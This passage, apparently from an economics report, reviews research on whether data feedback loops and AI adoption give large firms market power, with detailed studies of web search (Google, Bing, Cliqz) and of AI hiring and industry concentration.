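|---|---|---|
| Importance of predictions | They are a main reason for choosing the product, as with TikTok's recommendations | Buyers care more about something else, such as a smart television's picture |
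| Learning curve | More data still add a lot of value, as with rare hazards in driver assistance | A modest amount of data is enough, as with thermostats |
| Age of data | Old data stay useful, or the leader keeps getting far more new data than its rivals | Old data lose value and rivals can get enough new data |
| Copying | Improvements are hidden, such as a better way to assign calls in a call centre | Rivals can see and imitate them, as with many software features |
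| Other sources of data | Only the leader's service generates the data, and it won't sell them | Rivals can get similar data elsewhere, as with video for detecting shoplifters |
| Type of learning | The firm learns both across users and about each user | It learns only about each user, so new customers are open to rivals |
| Prices | Prices are fixed, or challengers can't finance early losses | Challengers can sell below cost while they learn |
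| Customers' expectations | Customers benefit from choosing the same firm and expect others to stay with the leader | Customers can switch together, or others' choices don't matter to them |
| Use of data | The leader improves its product | The leader mainly charges customers more |

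## Search engines: what extra data is worth

Web search meets most of the conditions for a data feedback loop, because a search engine predicts which pages a user wants, charges the user nothing, and records what the user does next. Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over why. Competition authorities blame the scale of Google's data and the contracts that make it the default search engine. Google replies that its results are better and that returns to data are modest. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring how much extra data improves search results and how many users an engine gains when its results improve.

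### How clicks train a search engine

A search engine keeps an index, a database of web pages. When somebody types a query, an algorithm picks pages from the index and ranks them. The engine also records click-and-query data, which is what people typed and which results they chose. Suppose 40 people searched for "freeze goat yogurt" and 25 skipped the first result and clicked the third. The engine can move the third result to the top for the next person. It can also use those clicks when somebody types "can goat yogurt go in the freezer", if it recognises that the two queries mean the same thing.

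Researchers often measure the quality of results by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result. Some count only clicks on the top result. Popular queries have higher click-through rates, but that doesn't prove that data caused the difference. Nearly everyone who types "facebook.com" wants the same page, and an engine with very little data would find that page too.

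### Following new queries as they gain clicks

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tries to separate the effect of data from the difficulty of the query. Five of its six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing. The paper uses a web browser's records of more than 500 billion searches on two large engines. In a simple comparison, the click-through rate was around 20 percentage points higher for queries with many past clicks than for queries with few.

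They then followed about 18,000 queries that were rare at first but collected between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks within a year. As each query gained its first thousand clicks, its click-through rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, from starting levels of 67% on one engine and 71% on the other. Most of the 20-point difference therefore seems to reflect easier queries. The 2-point gain came from the engine getting better at putting the right pages near the top, not from new web pages, since about 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already had in its index.

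Whether 2 percentage points is a lot depends on how well a newcomer could do without the data. He et al. give the example of an entrant that starts at 60% when established engines are at 70%. A gain of 2 or 3 points would close 20% to 30% of that gap.

Data about one query can also improve the results for another. He and colleagues grouped queries that led people to click on the same pages, and found that 1.1 billion rare queries expressed only about a tenth as many different intentions. With more data, an engine can connect more of its rare queries to common ones that it already answers well. These connections help every engine with rare queries, but they help a large engine more because it has more of them.

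Data about the person searching may also help. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) studied searches on Yahoo and found that results improved as a query was repeated, and improved faster when the engine had more information about the people searching. User data and search volume were therefore complements, as they are in Colla Rizzi's formula when examples are few. An engine that can follow the same people over time may learn more from each search than a rival with as many anonymous users. Sapi worked at the European Commission, which has brought competition cases against Google.

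### An experiment on a small engine

He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would keep the query the same and vary the amount of past data, but they couldn't run it. Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran one in April 2020, a few days before closing. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The researchers drew 5,000 queries from a week of searches by German users of Cliqz's software, which recorded their searches on any engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index fixed and produced results for each query using all its click records and using 11 smaller shares of them, down to 0.1%. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries at five of these data levels. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine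 had produced each list. The table shows how often people made the queries in each group and the average ratings when Cliqz used all its data. A rating of 7 means completely satisfied.

| Queries | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
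| Rare | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

Cliqz's results came close to Google's for the three more popular groups of queries, and Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to get near its best results there. For the two rare groups, its results were still improving when it used all its data. Halving the data lowered the average rating by about 0.3 points for the rarest queries and made no difference for the most popular ones.

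The two rare groups made up 74% of the traffic. When ratings are weighted by traffic, Google leads Cliqz by about 0.75 points, and rare queries account for more than nine tenths of that lead. Better data probably can't explain the whole gap, because Google also had a different index and algorithm. Klein and colleagues say they can't tell whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data.

Part of the gap comes from queries for which Cliqz returned no results. According to Klein and colleagues' supplementary materials, this happened for 3% of the rated queries with full data and about half with 1% of the data. The researchers gave every empty list the lowest rating, 1. When they kept only queries for which Cliqz returned results at every data level, Google's lead on the rarest queries fell from 1.0 points to about 0.5. These queries were probably easier, so the smaller figure may understate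 the gap.

Klein and colleagues believe that their experiment understates the value of data, partly because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. But the way they removed data could have overstated its value for rare queries. They multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the share of data they were keeping, then rounded down. A page with a single click for a query therefore lost it as soon as the data fell to 90%. If they had deleted a tenth of all clicks at random, nine out of ten such pages would have kept theirs. This rounding may explain part of the steep fall for rare queries.

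The 74% figure also may not hold for larger engines, because a query that is rare among Cliqz's users may be common at Google. Allcott and colleagues found that queries made fewer than 100 times a year (about twice a week) accounted for about 39% of searches on Bing. The two samples cover different countries and periods, but a larger engine should have a smaller share of rare queries, because it receives the same query more often. This is one reason an engine with few users has a harder job than one with many, even with the same algorithm.

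The German Ministry of Finance funded the study. Jens Prüfer, one of its authors, and Schottmüller developed the tipping model described earlier. Prüfer had argued before the study that dominant search engines should be required to share data.

### Losing a larger rival's suggestions

A small search engine can sometimes buy help from a large one. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese company whose mobile app suggests ways to complete a query as users type. About 100 million people used these suggestions each month. The company combined its own suggestions with others bought from China's leading search engine, and its algorithm chose which to show.

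For 108 days in 2021, the company randomly divided about 2.4 million users into two groups. One group kept getting suggestions from both sources, and the other got only the company's own. The algorithm and the appearance of the app stayed the same. Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often and pressed the ordinary search button 5.7% more often, but they didn't search less.

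The effect on search results was smaller. Lei and colleagues estimated that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions lowers clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. At that rate, losing the leader's suggestions would reduce clicks on the top result by about 0.9%.

The company also recovered part of the loss. Users without the leader's suggestions clicked 8% to 9% less in the first three weeks, but the gap was about half as large over the whole experiment. The gap was smaller for queries that the same user or other users had already made, which suggests that the company was learning from its own data. It also narrowed among people who were new to the search bar, so Lei and colleagues found no sign that users had just got used to worse suggestions. They warn that a company that relies on a larger rival's suggestions may be slower to build up its own data.

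The experiment can't separate the benefit of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, because the company bought finished suggestions that depended on both. The company also had a large user base of its own, so a small start-up might not have caught up as quickly. Chinese public research funds paid for the study.

### Keeping search records for less time

If old searches are very valuable, a search engine should get worse when it has to give them up. Chiou and Tucker's *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017) looked for such a decline after European regulators asked search engines to keep personal data for less time. Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Google didn't change its policy.

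The researchers measured how often British users left one search engine for another search site, which could mean that they hadn't found what they wanted. If the shorter periods had made results worse, more people should have repeated their searches elsewhere. But traffic from Yahoo and Bing to other search sites hardly changed relative to traffic from engines that kept their policies. After Bing's change, the share going to a typical search site fell by about 0.05 percentage points, from an average of 0.85%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

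This is weak evidence about the value of click-and-query data, because the policies were mainly intended to make the records anonymous. Microsoft, for example, said it would delete the internet address attached to each search after six months, which it could do without deleting the query or the click. An engine could then still learn that people who search for frozen yogurt prefer a certain page, even if it no longer knew who they were. Chiou and Tucker also acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle changes in quality. It would not detect a slightly worse result if the user settled for it and didn't search again.

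The result is more informative about old personal histories, which seem to have been of little use for ordinary searches. In 2011, however, Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months, saying it needed more to offer personalised services. The study had no outside funding, though Tucker had received money from Google for other research.

### Why people stay with Google

Better results help an engine compete only if users notice them and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with a field experiment in 2024. They recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel, and 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers 1,461 of them, 96% of whom mainly used Google at the start.

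The researchers assigned Google users at random to one of four main groups:

- The control group got instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search engines.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- The default-change group got an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days. Those who accepted had to change back by themselves.
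- The switch-bonus group got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. At the end, they had to choose an engine again.

Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group switched to Bing, so it seems most Google users weren't staying just because changing a setting was too much trouble. Of the Bing users given an active choice, 14% switched to Google.

More people changed their minds after trying Bing. Among people offered $10 to use it for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Some of the effect may therefore be habit, but these people had still been choosing Google without knowing how they would feel about Bing.

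Many also stayed with whatever engine they had. In the default-change group, 81% accepted the offer, and 46% of those who switched were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people who had stayed with Bing why, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

From these choices, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never think about which search engine they use. The typical user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent difference can move many people because a large group hardly cares which engine they use. Even a $1 payment raised Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks. Other users feel strongly, as a $25 payment raised Bing's share only to 74%.

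Google's default position therefore protects it in two ways. Inattentive users don't switch, and others never find out that they might like Bing. Neither effect depends on Google having more data. In 2024, a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and put its annual spending on default positions at $26 billion.

### Do users respond to worse results?

For some people who accepted $10 to use Bing, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the unpaid results on each page, so the best ones were usually at the bottom. Clicks on the top result fell from 24% to about 9%. These users also rated Bing lower than people who saw the normal order did.

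Yet the people who had seen the reversed results were not clearly more likely to leave Bing. Once everyone could choose freely again, Bing's share was 3.4 percentage points lower among them. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of about 9 points. The experiment rules out a very large loss of users, but it can't distinguish a small loss from a moderate one.

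Two weeks may also be too short, because people might put up with poor results while they are being paid, then gradually lose patience over a year. But Allcott and colleagues point out that Google's own experiments had similar results. According to the US court, those experiments suggested that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

### How much Google's data would help Bing

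Microsoft gave Allcott and colleagues access to Bing's search logs. They took 43,991 queries that nobody had typed into Bing for a year and followed them for the next year. Users may change between early and late searches for the same query. When a story breaks, people click to read it, but later they may only want to check a date. To avoid counting such changes, the researchers used only changes in click-through that they could link to a change in the top result. They assumed that more data about a query affect clicks only through the results and their order.

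The curve they fitted has the form

click-through rate = starting rate + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where n is the number of earlier searches for the query and β (beta) sets the size of the gains. θ (theta), which stood for customers' taste in an earlier model, here sets how quickly the gains shrink. They estimated β at 0.0056 and θ at about 0.95. When θ is close to 1, the curve is nearly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. Going from 100 searches to 200 adds about 0.5 percentage points, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.6. The second step takes 50 times as many extra searches.

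These estimates are close to earlier ones. As searches increase from 300 to 1,900, Bing's click-through rate rises by 1.5 points on this curve, compared with about 2 points in He and colleagues' study. From 1 to 5,000 searches, it rises by 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 in Schäfer and Sapi's study.

A logarithmic curve never levels off, so a larger engine always has some advantage, but that advantage can be small, as in the earlier example with an exponent near zero. Allcott and colleagues predict that if Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

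That gain is small compared with the damage from reversing the results. If a 15-point fall in clicks on the top result lowers Bing's market share by 3.4 points, a 1.3-point rise would proportionally add about 0.3 points. Even if the true loss was 9 points, the gain would be less than 1 point. This scaling applies only to people who have already tried Bing, since others wouldn't notice the improvement.

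Allcott and colleagues also used their model to predict Bing's share of US desktop searches under different conditions. The last column shows the change in consumer surplus, which is how much better off users would be, in dollars.

| Condition | Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | 11% | none |
| No inattention or switching costs | 11% | +$5.47 |
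| Users also know how good each engine is | 24% | +$5.92 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 12% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 26% | +$0.06 |
| Google gives Bing its click-and-query data | 11% | +$0.01 |

Removing inattention and switching costs hardly changes Bing's share, because about as many users leave Bing as join it. Bing's share rises to 24% only when users also know what both engines are like. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so most of its lead seems to come from users who prefer it. Making Bing the default everywhere moves far more searches to Bing, but many of those would come from inattentive users who prefer Google.

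Data sharing has almost no effect in the model because it improves Bing only slightly and few users respond. The effect remains small under the strongest response to quality that the experiment allowed, and also when users know how good both engines are.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They studied only new queries, so they had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also left out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of an index over more users. The participants were younger, better educated and richer than the average American adult, and the experiment didn't include phones, where changing search engine may be harder. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation and had belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded.

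### A tiny entrant and an established rival

Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data about past searches is necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to leave Google's market share almost unchanged. Both conclusions matter for [orders that require Google to share data], but they concern search engines of very different sizes.

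Google has about eight times as many US desktop searches as Bing, which is three doublings. At roughly half a point of click-through per doubling, Google's advantage would be about 1.5 points, close to the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues predict. An engine with a thousandth of Google's searches is ten doublings behind and might trail by about 5 points. These estimates are rough because the curve describes Bing's algorithm, and another engine might learn faster or slower.

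The German ratings fit this pattern. On the rarest queries, Bing was only 0.24 points behind Google, while Cliqz was one point behind. Bing already had most of the benefit it could get from data, but Cliqz sometimes returned no results. Users who barely react when Bing's results appear in the wrong order might react much more strongly to an empty page. Nobody has measured that response, so we can't use the small effect of data sharing on Bing's market share to predict its effect on a new engine's share.

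Better results don't guarantee more users, even for an established engine. Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, and Klein and colleagues note that market shares had hardly changed by September 2024. They take this as a sign that a better algorithm can't make up for a lack of data. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests another explanation, that most Google users never tried the improved Bing. If so, most of them wouldn't notice improvements from more data either.

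For Google and Bing, the data feedback loop looks weak. When Allcott and colleagues allowed an engine's results to improve as it gained users, the predicted changes in market share grew by only about 1%. But their model doesn't include investment decisions, and a two-month experiment can't show whether Google's lead has discouraged innovation, as Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts.

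## Adoption of a general-purpose technology and industry concentration

Google and Bing were built around prediction, but a grocer that buys its first forecasting system has to change how it works before the forecasts are much use. If the system predicts each shop's yogurt sales every night but the dairy delivers only on Mondays, the grocer must arrange more frequent deliveries, change the warehouse shifts and decide when a shop manager may override the forecasts. Economists call these innovations by a technology's users "co-invention". Co-invention takes time and money, so a general-purpose technology spreads slowly. Firms that can afford to start early may get ahead even if their data are no better than their competitors'.

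Electricity is the usual precedent for the adoption of a general-purpose technology. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) recount in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that it was first used mainly for street lighting and street railways. Later, manufacturers developed washing machines and refrigerators, and factory owners reorganised production. Most of the productivity growth came from these later innovations.

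Cloud computing, in which firms rent computers over the internet, is a more recent case. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues studied how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms used the computers they rented. Firms' efficiency rose by 33% in their first year and took four years to level off. Firms that started out less efficient improved faster, which reduced the differences between firms by 60%, although large differences remained after ten years. Divisions of the same firm rarely learned from one another, so a large firm may have to learn the same lesson several times.

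### Does machine learning qualify?

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to test whether machine learning looks like a general-purpose technology. They compared 21 emerging technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and robotics, on four measures.

| Feature of a general-purpose technology | Measure in job advertisements |
|---|---|
| Wide use | How evenly advertisements that mention the technology are distributed across industries |
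| Continuing improvement | The number of research jobs that mention it, and their share of all jobs that mention it |
| Innovation by users | How evenly research jobs that mention it are distributed across industries |

The Gini coefficient was used to measure how evenly job advertisements were spread across industries. It is 0 if every industry has the same number of advertisements and close to 1 if one industry has nearly all of them. Machine learning consistently ranked at or near the top, together with related skills such as data science and natural language processing. It also looked more general in 2019 than telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as a general-purpose technology. An older method based on patents gave similar rankings, and the job measures helped predict later changes in the patent measures.

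The test can only rank technologies against each other, because nobody knows what score a general-purpose technology should get. It may also miss early-stage technologies, such as quantum computing. It doesn't show which firms benefit, since a technology can be used in every industry but mostly by the largest firm in each.

### Large firms adopt first

Large firms are more likely to use AI. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites a US Census survey in which about 18% of businesses, employing about 32% of workers, used AI around the end of 2025. The average user therefore had about twice as many employees as the average non-user.

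Even among companies that are already big, the largest are more likely to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines which listed US companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have bought it. But among the buyers, larger companies used it less per employee, so counting buyers overstates how far ahead large companies are.

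*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests three reasons why large companies adopt more AI: they can spread the fixed costs over more revenue, have more data, and often face more pressure from competitors. But in its figures, adoption doesn't rise steadily with company size. Outside the technology sector, companies with moderate AI use had about 2% to 6% fewer employees than those with minimal use. Only companies that had built AI deeply into their business were larger, by about 20%.

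Size can also make co-invention harder. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that AI's biggest benefits may require a firm to redesign a whole system of decisions. A grocer that starts ordering from a daily forecast, for example, has to adjust its deliveries, staffing and shelf space too. The owner of five shops might make these changes in a week, while a chain with a thousand shops may have to renegotiate contracts and rebuild warehouses. Firooz and colleagues mention a survey in which small businesses expected to switch to AI more easily than their larger, more rigid competitors, but adoption figures so far suggest the opposite.

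### Firms that hired AI workers before 2019

The main evidence on what happened after firms adopted AI comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI skills. To identify those skills, they analysed about 180 million US job advertisements and calculated how often each skill appeared alongside terms such as "machine learning". TensorFlow, a machine-learning software package, did so 90% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched for the most AI-related skills in résumés covering about 64% of the US workforce.

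The study's main comparison covers 1,052 listed US companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. When one company's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales grew by about 19.5% more over the eight years, or roughly 2% a year, and its employment grew by about 18% more.

The smallest companies did not share in this growth. The researchers divided each sector's companies into three groups by number of employees in 2010. For the same increase in AI workers, sales grew by about 20% more in the largest group and 18% more in the middle group, but no faster in the smallest. Leaving out the very largest companies made little difference to the overall result. Even the smallest third were listed companies, so the study provides little evidence about much smaller businesses, such as a grocer with five shops.

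Two checks count against the explanation that companies hired more AI workers simply because they were already successful and had more money to spend. First, companies that hired AI workers had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their sales rose only two to three years later. The second check relies on companies' tendency to keep recruiting from the same universities. Some had long hired from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which made it easier for them to find AI workers when demand rose sharply after 2012. Using only the differences in AI hiring that came from these connections, the researchers estimated that the same increase in AI workers raised sales by about 32%. The margin of error is wide, from about 2% to 61%, and the method works only if the connections didn't help the companies grow in other ways.

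Companies that invested in AI registered about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but no more patents on production processes. Their costs rose about as fast as their sales, and sales per worker didn't change, so the growth didn't come from the kind of saving in the yogurt example. The growth looks more like the exception in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, in which firms use data to design new products, than like a retailer gradually removing errors from its forecasts. However, *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a comparison of research on business use of AI, lists a later study of European and US firms from 2019 to 2024 in which AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with most of the gain in large firms.

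Babina and colleagues also found that, across 275 industries, the top firm's share of sales rose by 2.2 percentage points more where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more. The figure fell to 1.4 points when they controlled for each industry's initial size and wages, and the evidence for it was fairly weak. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by 0.012, enough to take an industry from 0.30 to about 0.31. The index rose more in census data that included unlisted firms, although the researchers could still count AI workers only at listed firms.

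The researchers caution that the industry results may not show cause and effect, since industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways. The check using universities supports their conclusion about the growth of individual firms, not the one about concentration. They think large firms gained more because those firms had more data, but they didn't measure how much data each firm had. Firms with more cash also invested more in AI, so money may partly explain the larger gains.

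### The link to concentration fades

Firooz and colleagues repeated the industry comparison and extended it to 2025. Their August 2026 paper is an incomplete draft. They measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills, which rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in industries where this share rose by one additional standard deviation. The main results cover industries with at least five listed firms, 88 in the first period and 86 in the second.

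| Outcome | Main results, 2010–2018 | Main results, 2019–2025 | All industries, 2010–2018 | All industries, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points | +5.6 points | −1.8 points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +1% | +23% | −2% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% | 0% | +4% |

AI hiring and industry concentration rose together in the first period, but they were no longer linked in the second, even though AI was spreading faster. Firooz and colleagues suggest that something had begun to offset large firms' advantage.

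The drop from 8.1 points to 0.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the later figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so a link of 1.4 points, the size Babina and colleagues found, is still possible. The two studies' estimates of the link before 2019 also differ, probably in part because the studies measured AI differently and covered different industries. The later period includes the pandemic, which moved sales between firms for reasons unrelated to AI.

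The evidence on markups is mixed. Firooz and colleagues report a positive link both before and after 2019, but only the later link remains when they include every industry. Babina and colleagues found no change in markups at companies that invested in AI before 2019. Even the later link doesn't show that firms gained power over their customers, because, as *Data and Markups* showed, better-informed firms can earn higher markups by choosing more profitable products.

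### How small adopters catch up

To explain why the link might fade, Firooz and colleagues built a model of an economy whose firms differ in productivity. The more productive firms are larger, and they can charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. Each firm can produce with ordinary workers alone, or it can pay a fixed cost to use AI as well, which also requires workers with AI skills. It adopts AI if

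profit with AI − fixed cost > profit without AI.

The fixed cost of adopting AI is higher for more productive firms, but so is the gain. Only firms above a certain level of productivity adopt it.

When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it can produce at lower cost, so they expand. Some smaller firms also start using it and win back sales. While AI is expensive, few small firms are close to adopting it, so the first effect is stronger. As the price keeps falling, more small firms adopt it, and eventually the second effect is stronger.

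Suppose a chain sells $40 million of yogurt a year and six smaller grocers sell $10 million each, which gives the chain 40% of the market. (These numbers are invented and don't come from the model.) At first only the chain can afford AI. Its sales rise to $50 million while each rival's fall to $9 million, so its share rises to 48%. Then AI gets cheaper and three of the rivals adopt it. They grow to $15 million each, while the other three shrink to $8 million each. The chain's sales rise again, to $52 million, but its share falls to 43%.

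Firooz and colleagues chose the model's settings to match US figures, including the share of firms using AI and the share of workers they employ. In the simulations, as the price of AI falls, concentration rises until about 15% of firms use AI and then declines. A similar peak appears when the fixed cost of adoption falls instead. A lower fixed cost does little for existing users, who have already paid it, but the first new adopters are also large firms, so concentration still rises at first.

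The position of the peak depends partly on the measure of concentration, which is the share of sales that goes to the largest 10% of firms. Until 10% of firms use AI, every firm that uses it is in that group, so smaller firms can't yet use AI to take sales from the group. Concentration also rises and then falls when measured by the share of the largest 1% of firms, so this pattern doesn't depend on the 10% cutoff.

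### Has the United States passed the peak?

With 18% of US businesses using AI, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as more firms adopt it. But the version of their model that they matched to the US economy has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly the rate at which AI's effect on concentration peaks. This implies that the effect is now about as large as it will get.

The adoption rate is uncertain. Firooz and colleagues cite a survey of executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms used AI, and another survey in which the figure was 78%. The model in which concentration peaks at 15% adoption was fitted to the Census survey, so these higher figures don't show that concentration passed its peak long ago. A different definition of adoption would also move the peak.

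The timing also fits the model only loosely. If adoption reached 18% only at the end of 2025, it was below 15% for at least part of the second period, and the model predicts that concentration was still rising then. Concentration would have risen slowly near the peak, which could help explain why the researchers found no link. The later results are therefore compatible with the model but aren't strong evidence for it.

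The model also does not show how long the change would take, because it compares economies in which every firm has already adjusted to a given price of AI. It leaves out the years that firms spend on co-invention. The number of firms is fixed, so small firms can catch up by adopting AI, but no start-up can enter and no firm can fail while it waits for AI to become affordable.

Markups can keep rising after concentration has started to fall. When the price of AI drops, firms that use it pass on only part of the saving, so the average markup rises at every level of adoption. When the fixed cost of adopting AI drops instead, the average markup eventually falls, because smaller firms with lower markups gain sales. Firooz and colleagues infer from the persistent link between AI and markups that the lower price has mattered more than the lower fixed cost. That inference is only as reliable as the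 markup results for the first period.

Concentration is also an imperfect measure of public benefit. In the model, the best policy is a subsidy of about 3% on the revenue of firms that use AI. It lowers the largest firms' share of sales but raises the average markup. The economy still gains the equivalent of about 0.35% of consumption because productivity rises. Taxing AI users would do harm because, like other firms with market power, they already produce too little.

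### Adding firms' own data

In the main version of the model, a firm's own data do not improve the AI it uses. Large firms still gain first because of the fixed cost alone, so their data need not have caused the rise in concentration before 2019.

Firooz and colleagues also tried a version in which a firm can improve its AI with its own data. What it gets from AI, data and skilled workers together is

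x = (A^(1−β) × d^β)^γ × s^(1−γ),

where A is the amount of AI it buys, d is its own data and s is its skilled labour. β (beta) sets the importance of the firm's own data, and γ (gamma) is the combined weight of AI and data. A firm's data are proportional to its output. With both β and γ at 0.3, concentration still rises and then falls as AI spreads.

The data advantage in this version is too mild to keep concentration rising. With these values, the exponent on data is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so a firm that doubles its data and changes nothing else increases x by only about 6%. As a firm grows, its data grow in proportion, but it also needs more AI and more workers, and growth alone doesn't lower its cost per unit. More productive firms still benefit, because they get more output, and so more data, from each worker.

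Firooz and colleagues have shown that small adopters can catch up when data give large firms a modest advantage. This advantage is much weaker than the feedback loops in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, which can trap a small firm, and in Prüfer and Schottmüller's, which can tip a whole market. Firooz and colleagues haven't shown that small adopters would catch up in a market like web search.

### Cheaper computing or easier data

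Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, offer another reason why AI might raise concentration at one time and lower it at another. In their model, the effect depends on which kind of technology improves. Firms use AI to learn from raw data, and more data can make a firm worse off if it has too little AI for the amount it collects. They call this problem informational entropy.

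Suppose a grocery chain has ten years of till receipts but can afford to analyse only one year of them. If computing gets cheaper, it can analyse the rest. A small grocer gains much less, because its few records already fit on a laptop. Cheaper computing should therefore favour firms with a lot of data. Access to processed data, which somebody else has already turned into a usable form, should have the opposite effect. Firms that can get this data need less AI of their own, so firms with little AI can compete.

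Mihet and colleagues tested both predictions on data from 2000 to 2023. They used the 2006 launch of Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing business, to study cheaper computing. They used the 2017 arrival of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to study easier access to processed data. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that cheaper computing increased the advantage of data-rich firms, while access to processed data narrowed the gap between firms with a lot of AI and firms with little. According to Firooz and colleagues, concentration rose with cheaper computing and fell with easier access to processed data.

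The second result is harder to interpret because of its date. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022, and few small firms could have used a language model much before then. Some of the narrowing may therefore have had other causes.

Research on China found the opposite effect for cloud computing. *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a 2024 study by Lu, Phillips and Yang, who found that cloud computing lowered concentration there between 2010 and 2020, while AI raised it. Both results on cloud computing could be right. Renting computers spares a small firm the cost of buying its own, but it also lets a data-rich firm analyse records that it couldn't process before. Either effect could be stronger, depending on the country and period.

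The two explanations for the fading link lead to different forecasts. If Firooz and colleagues are right, further falls in the price of AI should reduce concentration, because more small firms will adopt it. If Mihet and colleagues are right, another large fall in the cost of computing could raise concentration again, unless processed data also become easier to get.

### What job advertisements and listed firms leave out

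Job advertisements show that a firm wants AI workers, not that it hired any or used them well. They also miss firms that buy ready-made AI. A grocer that subscribes to a forecasting app, for example, may never advertise for an AI specialist. The test for 2019 to 2025 could therefore overlook many of the small adopters that the model relies on. Babina and colleagues partly addressed this by also searching résumés for about a hundred AI products made by other companies, and their results hardly changed. But their data end in 2018, before renting AI became common.

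The search terms are another possible source of error. Firooz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to suggest keywords for generative AI. Its list includes "transformers", which are also electrical equipment, and "PPO", which is both a method for training AI and a common type of American health insurance. Any advertisements counted by mistake would make a real link harder to detect. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) uses records of the software and equipment installed at each business site instead of job advertisements. This measures adoption more directly, although an installed product may go unused.

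The measures of concentration have a similar gap. The main results in both US industry studies cover only listed companies, which account for about a quarter of US employment. For example, if two listed chains sell $60 million and $40 million of yogurt and private grocers sell another $100 million, the larger chain has 60% of listed companies' sales but only 30% of the market. If the private grocers then adopt AI and double their sales, the larger chain's market share falls to 20%, but its share of listed companies' sales is still 60%. The fall in concentration that Firooz and colleagues predict could therefore happen without appearing in their data.

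Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that companies with more AI have higher stock-market values relative to their assets, but the link is much weaker when the paper compares each company with itself in different years. This suggests that companies that were already highly valued were more likely to adopt AI. The same could be true of industries if a leading firm that is already outgrowing its rivals for other reasons spends some of its profits on AI workers.

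## What changes when firms can rent a trained model

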